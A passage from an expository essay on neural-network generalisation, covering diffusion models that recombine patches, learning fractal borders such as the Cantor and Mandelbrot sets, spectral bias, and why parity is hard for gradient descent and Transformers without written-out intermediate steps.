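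Experiments that change the training data avoid the sampling problem. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training first on sequences generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills, and which skills improved depended on the algorithm. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that a short warm-up on such abstract data improved models later trained on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The abstract sequences contain nothing about the topics of the later texts, so they can't have helped by supplying neighbours with similar content. They may have taught the models reusable operations, or simply given later training a better starting point.

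### New pictures from old patches

Diffusion models show how dense coverage and new combinations can work together. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. For a fixed set of training pictures, the mathematically ideal way to do this is a form of local averaging. At each step, the model estimates the clean picture as an average of all the training pictures, giving more weight to those that look more like the current noisy one. As the noise shrinks, a single training picture gets nearly all the weight, and the process ends with an exact copy of it. An ideal diffusion model would therefore only reproduce its training pictures, but real diffusion models can produce new ones.

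*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains this by two limits on convolutional networks. Each output pixel depends only on a local patch of the input, and the network applies the same rule at every position. Within these limits, the best a network can do is average patches instead of whole pictures. It compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of that size in the training set, regardless of position. Different regions can then end up with patches from different training pictures, as long as overlapping patches agree.

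The theory predicts the individual pictures that small trained networks produce. Given the same starting noise, its formula typically accounted for 90% or more of the variation in pixel values on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. It also explains why such models sometimes draw the wrong number of limbs, since a small patch contains no information about how many sleeves or legs are elsewhere in the picture.

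Dense data still matter here, but at the level of patches. If a picture had 16 regions and each could take any of 1,000 known patches, there would be 10⁴⁸ possible pictures. Neighbouring patches must agree, which rules out most of these pictures but still leaves far more than any training set contains. Whether the result counts as interpolation depends on the level, because the model averages over nearby patches but produces whole pictures that are far from every training example. The theory is less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture. On CIFAR-10 it accounted for only about three-quarters of the variation in these networks' output, and the networks' pictures tended to be more coherent than the patchworks the theory predicted.

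## Learning functions with fractal structure

When labels stay constant over wide regions, as digit labels do, a network can make mistakes mainly near the borders between classes. A fractal border has new detail at every scale, yet many fractals come from repeating a very short rule. Such borders should be hard to learn if networks interpolate, but might be easy if networks learn short programs.

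### How a rough border slows local averaging

We measure a set's fractal dimension by covering it with small boxes of side $\varepsilon$ and counting them. If the count grows like $\varepsilon^{-D}$ as the boxes shrink, the set has dimension $D$. Halving the side doubles the count for a smooth curve, so $D=1$, and quadruples it for a filled square, so $D=2$. A very jagged curve has a dimension between 1 and 2.

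Suppose such a border separates two classes in $d$ dimensions. Each box has volume $\varepsilon^d$, so the points within about $\varepsilon$ of the border make up a share of about $\varepsilon^{-D}\times\varepsilon^d=\varepsilon^{d-D}$ of the space. With $N$ evenly spread examples, a new point's nearest neighbour is about $N^{-1/d}$ away. A learner that copies this neighbour's label can be wrong only if the border passes between the two points. Setting $\varepsilon=N^{-1/d}$ therefore gives an error of at most about

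$$N^{-(d-D)/d}$$

In the plane, halving the error takes 4 times as much data if $D=1$ and about 1,000 times as much if $D=1.8$. Cutting it from 8% to 1% takes 64 times as much data in the first case and about a billion times as much in the second. (Stone's rate for smooth functions doesn't apply here, because the label jumps at the border.)

The Mandelbrot set is an extreme case, since its border has dimension 2 and the exponent is zero. To test a point $c$ of the plane, treated as a complex number, start with $z=0$ and repeatedly replace $z$ with $z^2+c$. The point belongs to the set if $z$ stays bounded. *Learning with Mandelbrot and Julia* (Tjahjono, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trained several methods on 10,000 labelled points and tested them on a million others. A vote among the three nearest neighbours, using only the coordinates, got 95.6% right, whereas always answering "outside" would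 get roughly 75%. The dimension determines how fast the error falls with more data, but the error can be small to begin with if most points are far from the border.

In small squares centred on the border, the neighbour vote got 91.1% right, and always answering "outside" got 82.5%. All four kinds of neural network that Tjahjono and colleagues tried there answered "outside" every time. The networks were small (the simplest had seven hidden units), so a larger one might well do better.

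The correct labels came from applying the rule itself for 100 steps. Applying it for only four steps, and answering "outside" if $z$ had moved more than 2 from the origin, got 78.9% of the whole picture right. The rule was less useful than neighbouring points until it had run for enough steps.

### A short rule for a million intervals

The middle-thirds Cantor set is what remains of the interval from 0 to 1 after repeatedly deleting the middle third of every remaining piece. After 20 rounds, 2²⁰ (1,048,576) intervals are left, and a learner that relies on neighbours needs examples in nearly all of them. Yet the rule for membership at that stage is short: a number belongs if none of its first 20 digits in base three is a 1 (ignoring the endpoints of the intervals). For example, 0.7 is 0.20022002... in base three, so it survives every round. The number 0.71 begins 0.201, so the third round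 removes it.

A random sample from the whole interval would make a poor test. The surviving pieces have a total length of about 0.0003, so always answering "outside" would be right 99.97% of the time. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, avoid this by drawing half of their examples from inside the set. They study a family of fractals, each built from a cube in $d$ dimensions and a list of $r$ maps. Each map places a shrunken copy of the cube in a different spot. Applying all the maps $n$ times gives a set of depth $n$, with $r^n$ pieces.

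A deep network can reverse this construction. One block of layers enlarges each of the $r$ copies to full size, lays them on top of each other, and marks any point that fell in a gap. The next block does the same to the result, so it processes all the copies at once. For the Cantor set, the first block sends 0.7 to $3\times0.7-2=0.1$, and later blocks send it to 0.3, 0.9 and back to 0.7, so it never lands in the middle third. The number 0.71 goes to 0.13 and then to 0.39, which is in the middle third, so the network marks it. In effect, each block reads off the next base-three digit. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that about $2n+1$ layers of $5dr$ units are enough, or 41 layers of ten units for 20 rounds of the Cantor set.

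A shallow network has no such economy. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces, and it has to be positive on every interval and negative in every gap, so it needs at least one piece per interval. With a single input, one hidden layer of $k$ units produces at most $k+1$ pieces, so it would need about a million units. Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. In general, a network with $t$ layers needs a width of at least

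$$k \ge \frac{d}{e}\,r^{\,n/(td)}$$

where $e\approx2.718$.

### When gradient descent gets no signal

Whether training can find the folding network depends on where the "outside" examples lie. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz describe this with an *approximation curve*, $P(j)$, which is the share of examples classified correctly after only the first $j$ rounds. It starts at one half, because half the examples are inside, and reaches 1 at round $n$. If many outside examples lie in the large early gaps, the curve rises early and a shallow network can do fairly well. If they all lie in the tiny gaps removed in the last round, the curve stays at one half until that round.

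Their main theorem concerns the Cantor set on a line and a network with $t$ layers of $k$ units and random starting weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no entry of the gradient is larger than

$$5\left(P(n')-\tfrac12\right)\qquad\text{for any}\qquad n>n'>\frac{\log(4tk^2/\delta)}{\log(3/2)}$$

After $n'$ rounds, the remaining intervals have a total length of $(2/3)^{n'}$. As $n'$ grows, it becomes very unlikely that any unit of the untrained network switches on or off inside one of them, so the network's output is a straight line across each interval. If all the outside examples lie in the finest gaps, each interval contains as many outside examples as inside ones, and by symmetry the two groups have the same average position. Because the output is a straight line, the two groups' contributions to the gradient cancel exactly. The gradient is therefore zero and the error is one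 half, even if the network is deep enough to represent the set perfectly.

This gradient is an average over unlimited data. Training on random batches moves the weights, but Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that these steps are very unlikely to make progress because the error surface is almost flat. The guarantee also applies only to extremely fine sets. For five layers of 100 units and 90% confidence, it requires 37 rounds, which leave intervals about $2\times10^{-18}$ long. Standard 64-bit numbers near 1 can't resolve differences that small.

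Their experiments used much coarser sets, built in five rounds, with 50,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. The main experiment used a two-dimensional Cantor set with a copy in each corner of a rectangle. The table shows the percentage of test examples classified correctly at the best width up to 400 units. "Coarse" means that the outside examples were spread evenly over the rounds, and "fine" means the finest arrangement tried.

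| Fractal | Copies per round | One layer, coarse | Five layers, coarse | Five layers, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 3 | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| Two-dimensional Cantor set | 4 | 74 | 99 | 78 |
| Pentaflake | 5 | 76 | 90 | 56 |
| Vicsek fractal | 5 | 68 | 86 | 59 |

Depth helped on every coarse set, and fine detail removed most of the benefit on every set except the Sierpinski triangle. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz suggest that the triangle is easy because three copies over five rounds make relatively few pieces. The density of the data fits this explanation. With 25,000 examples inside each set, the triangle has about 100 for each of its 243 smallest pieces, the Cantor set has 24 per piece, and the other two sets have 8. The networks may have succeeded on the triangle because the examples covered it densely, without finding the folding procedure. The experiments measured only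 accuracy, so they can't show whether the networks found it.

### Does depth help only when shallow networks already do something?

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that their result holds generally: if a deep network can represent a distribution exactly, but shallow networks do barely better than chance on it, then gradient-based training of the deep network will fail. On this view, training can use depth to refine a rough answer only if shallow networks can already give one.

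Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of this. They showed that, for a fixed number of inputs, exact gradient descent from a standard random start can't learn a function unless some three-layer network does at least slightly better than chance on it. For example, a function that alternates between $+1$ and $-1$ across $2^n$ equal intervals fails this condition, though a deep network can easily represent it.

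The proof doesn't cover stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only a few random examples. Malach and colleagues point to an earlier theorem that networks trained on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm. A general impossibility result for this kind of training would therefore have to rely on unproved assumptions, such as those used in cryptography.

Some proofs also show that depth helps. Safran and Lee (2021), in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, showed that gradient descent can train a network to tell whether a point lies within a certain distance of the origin if the network applies a second nonlinear step at its output. Without that step, a network of reasonable size can't get below a certain error. Shallow networks still seem able to approximate such functions roughly, so this result doesn't refute the conjecture.

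In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) studied data that resemble a fractal made of symbols. A label expands into $s$ symbols, each of those expands into $s$ more, and so on for $L$ levels, with $m$ possible expansions for each symbol. They proved that a deep convolutional network can learn to recover the label from about $m^L$ examples, while a shallow network is conjectured to need about $m^{s^L}$. With $m=s=2$ and $L=5$, and ignoring constant factors, that is 32 examples for the deep network and 4 billion for the shallow one.

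The proof applies to a network that is trained one layer at a time and given the right patch size in advance. It also requires the label to correlate with the low-level parts, so that the lowest layer can learn something useful before the layers above it have learned anything. The finest Cantor distribution lacks this correlation. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) describes a similar process for other layered functions, in which gradient descent turns one high-dimensional problem into a sequence of lower-dimensional ones.

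People can also supply the missing clues. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) considers training data with many labels per example, where each label is a simple function of simpler labels. A picture of a car might also have labels for its wheels, its windows and its curved lines. With such labels, layer-by-layer training can learn functions that need very deep circuits, including some that probably can't be learned from the final label alone. Daniely suggests that the internet provides labels at every level of difficulty, and that language models succeed largely for this reason. Danhofer and colleagues make a similar argument about separate training data for each small part.

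### Slow waves before fast ones

Another way to describe coarse and fine detail is to write a function as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues, in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), found that networks learn the slow waves first. Random changes to a trained network's weights disturbed its slow waves less than its fast ones. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), they also found that adding fast noise to the training data did not disturb the network's performance.

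*On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reviews a simple explanation. For a unit with input weight $w$, the influence of a wave of frequency $k$ on training contains the factor

$$e^{-\pi|k|/(2|w|)}$$

This factor is about 290,000 times smaller for $k=10$ than for $k=2$ when $w=1$, but only about 12 times smaller when $w=5$. So when the weights are small, the slow part of the error dominates the gradient. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) gives another reason for the bias toward slow waves in ReLU networks, which is that only a vanishingly small share of the possible weight settings produces fast waves. This resembles Valle Pérez and colleagues' argument that simple functions are common among random networks.

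*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) explains that the strength of the preference depends on the type of unit, and that ReLUs weaken it because they allow kinks. The error in the fast waves can remain even after the total error has almost stopped falling. The same paper calls the preference a partial explanation of why networks do well on natural data, which consist mostly of slow variation. In the finest Cantor distribution, the inside and outside examples balance out at every coarser scale, so there is no slow variation for a network to learn first.

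A common remedy is to replace an input $x$ with the sines and cosines of several multiples of $x$. Aguilar and colleagues' circular coordinates are the simplest case. With large multiples, inputs that are close together on the line can be far apart in the new coordinates, so the network can produce different outputs for them without a steep slope.

With the right frequencies, even the Cantor set becomes easy. Multiplying $x$ by $3^{j-1}$ and dropping the whole-number part leaves a fraction whose first base-three digit is the $j$th digit of $x$. This digit is 1 when the fraction lies in the middle third, which happens when

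$$\cos(2\pi\,3^{j-1}x) < -\tfrac12$$

A network that receives these cosines for $j=1$ to 20 therefore needs only 20 units in one hidden layer. Each unit checks one digit, so 20 simple tests replace a million intervals. But choosing powers of three as the frequencies already gives the network most of the rule. Aguilar and colleagues found that a network given slightly wrong frequencies can fit its training data well and still fail elsewhere.

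### Which magnet will the pendulum reach?

Fractal-like borders also occur in physics. An iron bob hung above three magnets and released from rest may swing erratically before friction stops it near one of them. If we colour each starting position by the magnet where the bob ends up, the three colours form a finely interwoven pattern, though it is not strictly a fractal.

In *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, Zhang and Cornelius (2022) tried to learn this pattern with a recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself at each time step. They used reservoir computing, which trains only the network's last layer and leaves the other weights random. The network predicted the right magnet only after it was given nearly the whole erratic part of the motion, by which time the bob could hardly escape the magnet it was near.

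They then tried a newer version that predicts the next position and velocity from a weighted sum of chosen functions of the recent ones. It needs only a few measurements to start. The result depended almost entirely on the functions:

| Functions supplied to the model | Starting positions with the right magnet |
|---|---|
| Powers and products of position and velocity | Only those close to a magnet |
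| 1,000 bumps of about the right shape for a magnet's force, at random places | 53.4% |
| The exact force terms | 98.6% |
| The exact force terms, trained on one swing | 85.0% |
| Force terms with the magnets misplaced by about 1% | Below 50% |

Random guessing would get 33.3%. The models with bumps fitted the training data almost perfectly, but in training they predicted only one step at a time, always from the true position. In a forecast, the model continues from its own previous prediction, so a tiny error can grow until the bob ends up at the wrong magnet. This sometimes happened even from starting positions in the training data.

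With the exact force terms, the model can act like a standard numerical method for solving the equations of motion. This is why it could learn a good deal about two of the magnets from a single swing that ended at the third. The result strongly supports Rocha and colleagues' rule that a model extrapolates when its computation has the same structure as the process behind the data, but it is weaker evidence about deep learning, because these models could not learn their own features.

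Later results are more mixed. *How more data can hurt* (2024) found that even with the exact terms, adding training swings could suddenly make an accurate model unstable, so that it predicted every bob would fly off to infinity. In *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025), an ordinary reservoir computer trained only on swings that ended at one magnet predicted the regions belonging to the others without being given the forces. It needed a larger network and more swings, and it had to be shown more of each new motion, which makes the forecast easier. Tjahjono and colleagues also cite work by Zhang and Gilpin, in which models trained on many kinds of time series gave competitive forecasts of chaotic systems that were not in their training data, and preserved statistical properties of the motion such as its fractal dimension.

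### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has a more general argument for why networks should fail on some simple rules. He calls a process computationally irreducible if no shortcut gives its outcome much faster than carrying out every step. A network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of computation for each answer. If an irreducible process runs for many more steps than the network can carry out, no amount of training data will let the network predict the outcome reliably.

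The argument is sound for networks that answer in one pass, if the process really is irreducible. Theorems in computer science show that some problems have no fast shortcut, but it is very hard to prove this for a particular natural process. A complicated picture is not enough evidence that a process is irreducible. For example, the Cantor set has a million intervals after 20 rounds, but the 20 cosine tests can all run at the same time. A small network could do this computation, but gradient descent fails on the finest version of the set because the training signal cancels.

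Irreducible computations can also have good approximate answers. Some points near the border of the Mandelbrot set take an enormous number of steps to escape, but a vote among neighbours still gets 95.6% of the whole picture right without running the rule. Irreducibility limits every method, including an ordinary computer program, so it is not evidence for either account of how networks generalise.

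A network can get around the limit on its layers by applying a learned step many times, as the pendulum models do, or by writing out intermediate results in a chain of thought. But repeating a step can magnify its errors. Each fold of the Cantor set triples any rounding error, so a network that uses 32-bit numbers could no longer locate the point after about 15 folds. A network given the point's base-three digits instead could check all of them without building up this error.

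## Functions that flip when one input changes

Gradient descent fails on the finest Cantor set because the examples are specially arranged so that the training signal cancels. With parity, almost the same cancellation occurs on ordinary random strings of bits. Parity also has the highest possible *sensitivity*, which is the number of single-symbol changes to an input that would change the correct answer. For the parity of all $n$ bits in a string, flipping any one bit changes the answer, so the sensitivity is $n$.

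### Every neighbour has the opposite answer

The string 10110100 has four ones, an even number. Changing any one bit leaves three or five, so its eight nearest neighbours all have an odd number of ones. Every eight-bit string differs in parity from all its nearest neighbours in the same way, so a learner that predicts parity by averaging the neighbours' labels would get any string wrong, even if it had seen the other 255.

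With longer strings, the training set rarely contains one that differs from a new string by a single bit. Among a million random 40-bit strings, the nearest to a new string is usually five or six bits away. Changing five bits flips the parity and changing six leaves it the same, so copying the nearest string's label is right only about 56% of the time.

Bengio, Delalleau and Roux (2005), in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, argued that any learner whose predictions depend mostly on nearby examples will struggle when the target varies a lot. *Representations of Highly Varying Functions by One Hidden Layer Networks* cites their theorem on kernel methods that measure similarity with a Gaussian, which falls off with distance. To classify every string of $d$ bits by its parity, such a method needs at least $2^d/2$ units, or about 550 billion for 40 bits. A network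 can do it with 40 simple threshold units. The first unit switches on if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on. Adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. Bengio and colleagues concluded that a function can vary a lot and still have a short description, so a learner that doesn't rely on nearby examples might learn it.

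### Fifty examples are enough

In the harder version of the problem, the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits, and the learner has to work out which bits count. Let $v_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ counts and 0 if it doesn't. Each training example then gives one equation, in which only odd and even matter. Suppose that, with three bits, 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even:

$$v_1+v_2=1,\qquad v_2+v_3=1,\qquad v_1+v_2+v_3=0 \pmod 2$$

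The first and third equations differ only by the term $v_3$ and have different labels, so $v_3 = 1$. The second equation then gives $v_2 = 0$, and the first gives $v_1 = 1$. The label is therefore the parity of the first and third bits, which determines the labels of the five strings the learner hasn't seen.

Gaussian elimination solves such equations for any number of bits $n$. It needs $n$ independent equations, and slightly more than $n$ random examples nearly always contain them. With 50 examples of 40 bits, the chance of failure is below one in a thousand. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives the running time as about $n^3$ steps.

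So the data contain the answer, and the obstacle is the learning method. The comparison is a little unfair to networks, since elimination assumes from the start that the rule is a parity. It also needs perfect labels, because one wrong label puts a false equation into the system. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) notes that computer scientists believe that with even slightly noisy labels, any method for finding $k$ relevant bits among $n$ needs a number of steps that grows roughly like $n^k$.

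### Why the gradient carries almost no signal

If we write the bits and labels as $+1$ and $-1$, a parity is the product of the relevant bits. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. A learner that has found only some of the relevant bits therefore predicts no better than chance, even if it has found 19 of 20.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed what this does to training. Let $f$ be the network's output and $h$ the target. With squared error, the gradient averaged over all strings is

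$$\mathbb{E}[f\,\nabla f]-\mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla f]$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly $h$ correlates with $\nabla f$, which is the same whichever parity is the target. Because the $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated, they behave like perpendicular axes. The squared lengths of an arrow's components along such axes add up to the squared length of the arrow, so if there are very many axes, most components must be tiny. If $G^2$ is the average squared size of $\nabla f$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a variance of at most

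$$\frac{G^2}{2^n}$$

That part is typically at most about 1/33,000 of $G$ for 30 bits and about $10^{-15}$ of $G$ for 100 bits, which is close to the rounding error of 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The bound holds for any architecture, so adding layers or units doesn't help. In the accompanying experiment, a network with one hidden layer was wide enough to represent every parity, but at around 30 bits its accuracy never rose above chance in a reasonable training time.

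An older argument leads to the same conclusion. A *statistical-query* learner can query only averages over the data, and each answer contains a small error. Any one average correlates noticeably with only a few parities, so the learner needs on the order of $n^k$ queries to find $k$ relevant bits. Gradient descent on averaged, slightly inexact gradients is a learner of this kind. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it uses each example exactly.

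Training on small batches falls between the two. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parity, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the rule from gradients on single random inputs. But *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) notes that the known successes need elaborate, non-random starting weights. Those successes show what information gradients can carry in principle, but they are weak evidence about standard training. Kim and Suzuki extended the hardness result to finite training sets and found that more data can make parity harder for gradient descent, because different parities correlate slightly by chance in a small sample and these correlations shrink as the sample grows.

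### Parities over a few bits

When only a few bits count, there are far fewer candidate subsets to distinguish. Thirty bits have about a billion subsets but only 27,405 subsets of four, so the signal is weak but usable. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones. For every combination, at least a fifth of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at one or more of the learning rates tried. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to an exponent proportional to $k$, though the exponent was larger for longer strings.

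Accuracy usually stayed at chance for most of the run and then rose sharply. The evidence suggests that the network was making gradual progress before the rise, rather than searching at random until it got lucky. In a million runs of one set-up, none finished unusually early, as some would have if the search were random. The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. The weights also moved steadily in a useful direction during the plateau, even though the error did not change.

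One ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1 shows where the hidden progress comes from. The unit is active when most of the bits are $+1$, so its activity correlates with each individual bit, and much more weakly with the product of three bits. Suppose that two of 31 bits are relevant. The gradient for a relevant bit's weight multiplies the label by that bit, which cancels the bit from the label and leaves only the other relevant bit. For an irrelevant bit, the multiplication leaves a product of three bits. The gradients are about 0.072 for the relevant weights and 0.0025 for the others, and a couple of hundred examples are enough to detect the larger one. With four relevant bits, the gradients are about 0.0025 and 0.0003, and detecting the larger one takes on the order of 160,000 examples.

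These results count against the idea that a network predicts from a fixed measure of similarity. Barak and colleagues prove that no fixed kernel as small as their networks can handle all of these parities, so the networks must have learned features. They also give a small counterexample to the principle Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proposed for fractals, that deep networks succeed only where shallow ones already do better than chance. A deep network reached near-perfect accuracy on a parity for which training one layer at a time could not beat chance.

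### Terms that build on one another

Compare two targets on bits written as $+1$ and $-1$:

$$x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3$$

The second target is easier to learn, although it looks more complicated. Its first term correlates with $x_1$ alone, so the network soon responds to that bit. Then $x_1x_2$ is only one bit away from something the network already computes, and after that so is $x_1x_2x_3$. The first target has no simpler terms to learn first, so the network has to find all three bits together.

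*The merged-staircase property* (2022) makes this precise. If the terms of a function can be put in an order where each adds at most one new variable, a two-layer network can learn it efficiently, and the condition is close to necessary. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to larger jumps. Their *leap* is the largest number of new variables that the network must pick up at once, and they conjecture that with $d$ inputs, training time grows as

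$$d^{\max(\text{Leap},\,2)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. For 100 inputs, that is about $10^4$ for the staircase, $10^6$ for the parity of three bits and $10^{10}$ for the parity of five. They proved a version for certain functions of normally distributed inputs. This fits the weaker form of the program view, in which training builds a program in useful stages.

### Fragile solutions in Transformers

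The argument about uncorrelated parities applies only when the subset of bits is unknown, so it does not cover full parity when the designer knows that every bit counts. Transformers still have trouble with full parity, and those that learn it on short strings tend to fail on longer ones.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) trace this to average sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For strings of 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101. The majority function, which returns the more common bit, has an average sensitivity of about 8, because flipping one bit can change the result only when the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by one. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

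Attention takes weighted averages over positions, so when it is spread evenly, each bit contributes only about $1/n$ of the result. To reverse the answer whenever one bit changes, the network has to magnify that small difference. It can do so with layer normalisation, a standard operation that divides a list of values by their spread, and so magnifies differences greatly when the spread is small. But this magnifies small errors in the weights as well. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a Transformer answers $+1$ or $-1$ and someone nudges its weights slightly in a random direction, then on long enough inputs the mean squared change in its output is at least about

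$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity this is 1, the same error as answering 0 every time. A nudge of any fixed size ruins the network once the strings are long enough. For majority, the ratio shrinks towards zero as strings get longer, so the theorem does not predict this failure.

In their experiments on strings of four to 30 bits, networks that computed parity became steadily more fragile as the strings grew, while those that computed majority or the first bit barely changed. They also trained Transformers on part of the truth table of a random ten-bit function. The networks' answers on the remaining strings were less sensitive than the true function. This preference for less sensitive functions resembles a preference for smooth functions more than one for functions with short descriptions.

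The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes where the solutions lie in weight space, not whether training reaches them. It covers Transformers that read the whole input at once. Recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time, learn full parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings.

### Eight bits in seven steps

A Transformer can work in a similar way by writing down the parity so far after each bit. For 10110100, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the chain of thought is:

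| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first entry is the same as the first bit. Each of the other seven is 0 if the previous entry and the next bit of the string match, and 1 if they differ.

These steps are no smoother than the original problem, because changing either of the two bits still reverses the result. But a step has only four possible cases, so a handful of training strings will contain them all, whereas no training set could densely sample the long strings themselves.

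Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the input is. This holds for parity and for any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do by reading its input once. In their experiments, Transformers that wrote out the running parity showed little fragility even at around 300 bits.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, use a different measure, the smallest number of symbols that one has to examine together to learn anything about the answer. For the parity of $k$ relevant bits, where $k$ is at most half the length, it is $k$. With the running parity written out, it is 2. (The measure gives the learner the total count of each symbol for free. By this measure full parity is easy, since the number of ones settles it, so it can't explain the fragility that Hahn and Rofin found.)

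### What the theorems assume

Most proofs that chain of thought makes parity learnable assume that the training data contain the correct steps. Wies and colleagues gave a recurrent network the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the full answer. They proved that the number of training updates then grows polynomially with the length of the string, whereas full gradient descent without the steps needs exponentially many. The result extends to every efficiently computable function if the training data include all the intermediate results, which fits Danhofer and colleagues' argument about small parts. Wies and colleagues also trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on the parity of 16 unknown bits out of 32. It learned the task easily with the steps but had learned nothing after two million updates without them.

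Kim and Suzuki's proof for a one-layer Transformer shows why the steps help so much. If a step's label is the product of two bits, that pair predicts the label perfectly, and every other pair is uncorrelated with it, so a single gradient update is enough to find the right pair. With 64 bits there are 2,016 pairs, compared with about $1.8\times10^{18}$ subsets of 32.

That proof uses teacher forcing, in which the network receives the correct earlier steps as input during training, even if its own were wrong. A second theorem drops teacher forcing, but the training error still compares every step with the correct one. In experiments on 64 bits, 32 of them relevant, a network trained only on final answers learned nothing. A network given the correct steps only as targets improved on some steps, but its final answers were never better than chance. The network solved the task when trained with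 teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones had become informative.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, compare visible and hidden steps directly. They consider a model that applies the same rule $T$ times. Let $D$ be the VC dimension of the possible rules, the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. The number of examples needed is then roughly proportional to

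$$D\,T \ \text{ with hidden steps}\qquad\text{and}\qquad D\log T\ \text{ with visible ones}$$

For a thousand steps, the factor falls from 1,000 to about 10 (using base-two logarithms). Reusing one rule at every step helps because each visible chain provides a thousand examples of it. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the guarantee no longer depends on $T$, even when the steps are hidden. But finding a rule that fits may then take an infeasible amount of computation, which is also why gradient descent fails on parity.

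Newer theory mostly still assumes the steps are visible. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a good learning guarantee for the parity of all bits when training includes the steps, and a much worse one when it doesn't. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) builds on the framework of Joshi and colleagues and also assumes the whole chain is visible.

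Letting a Transformer write intermediate symbols is not enough by itself. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues considered the task of telling whether three marked points lie on one large loop or on three separate ones. They proved that a Transformer that gets no feedback on what its intermediate symbols should be can't learn to do even slightly better than chance. They conjecture that the same holds for every task that requires examining many symbols together.

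### Can reinforcement learning find the steps?

Reinforcement learning on final answers gives this kind of feedback. The model can write any steps, and training makes the outputs that led to a correct answer more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simple one-layer Transformer can discover a procedure this way. Each problem lists the links of two chains in scrambled order and gives a starting point. The model writes one point after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and it earns a reward if that is the end of the chain it started on. Training leads it to follow the chain link by link, although moving back and forth along the right chain would earn nearly the same reward. The trained model also works on problems that need more steps than those in training.

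The proof requires enough easy examples, meaning ones that start near the end of their chain. On these, even an untrained model sometimes makes the one or two correct moves by chance, and the reward reinforces behaviour that also helps from farther away. Without easy examples, the model's behaviour stays essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training. This is consistent with the negative result of Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, whose loop task has no easy cases.

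Parity should be harder to discover in this way, because a single random step leaves the final answer with only a 50% chance of being right. A model that guesses one of 39 steps and performs the rest correctly earns no more reward on average than a model that guesses from the start. The first successes would have to come on very short strings.

Experiments closer to parity have given the model a head start. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained a Transformer on strings of 50 bits, with a mix of short answers and long ones with the steps written out. When long answers were rare, the model failed on new strings after ordinary training but succeeded with reinforcement learning added. The steps were already in the data, so reinforcement learning may only have made the model use them more often, because an answer with correct steps always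 earns the reward and a guess earns it half the time.

*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses a generalisation of parity in which the model combines a sequence of 32 rearrangements of five objects. Its models also learned from written-out chains before reinforcement learning. In a first attempt, they had already reached perfect accuracy by the end of this earlier training, so every answer earned the same reward and reinforcement learning changed nothing. None of these experiments shows a network discovering the running parity of long strings from final answers alone.

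### Interpolation over steps, but not over strings

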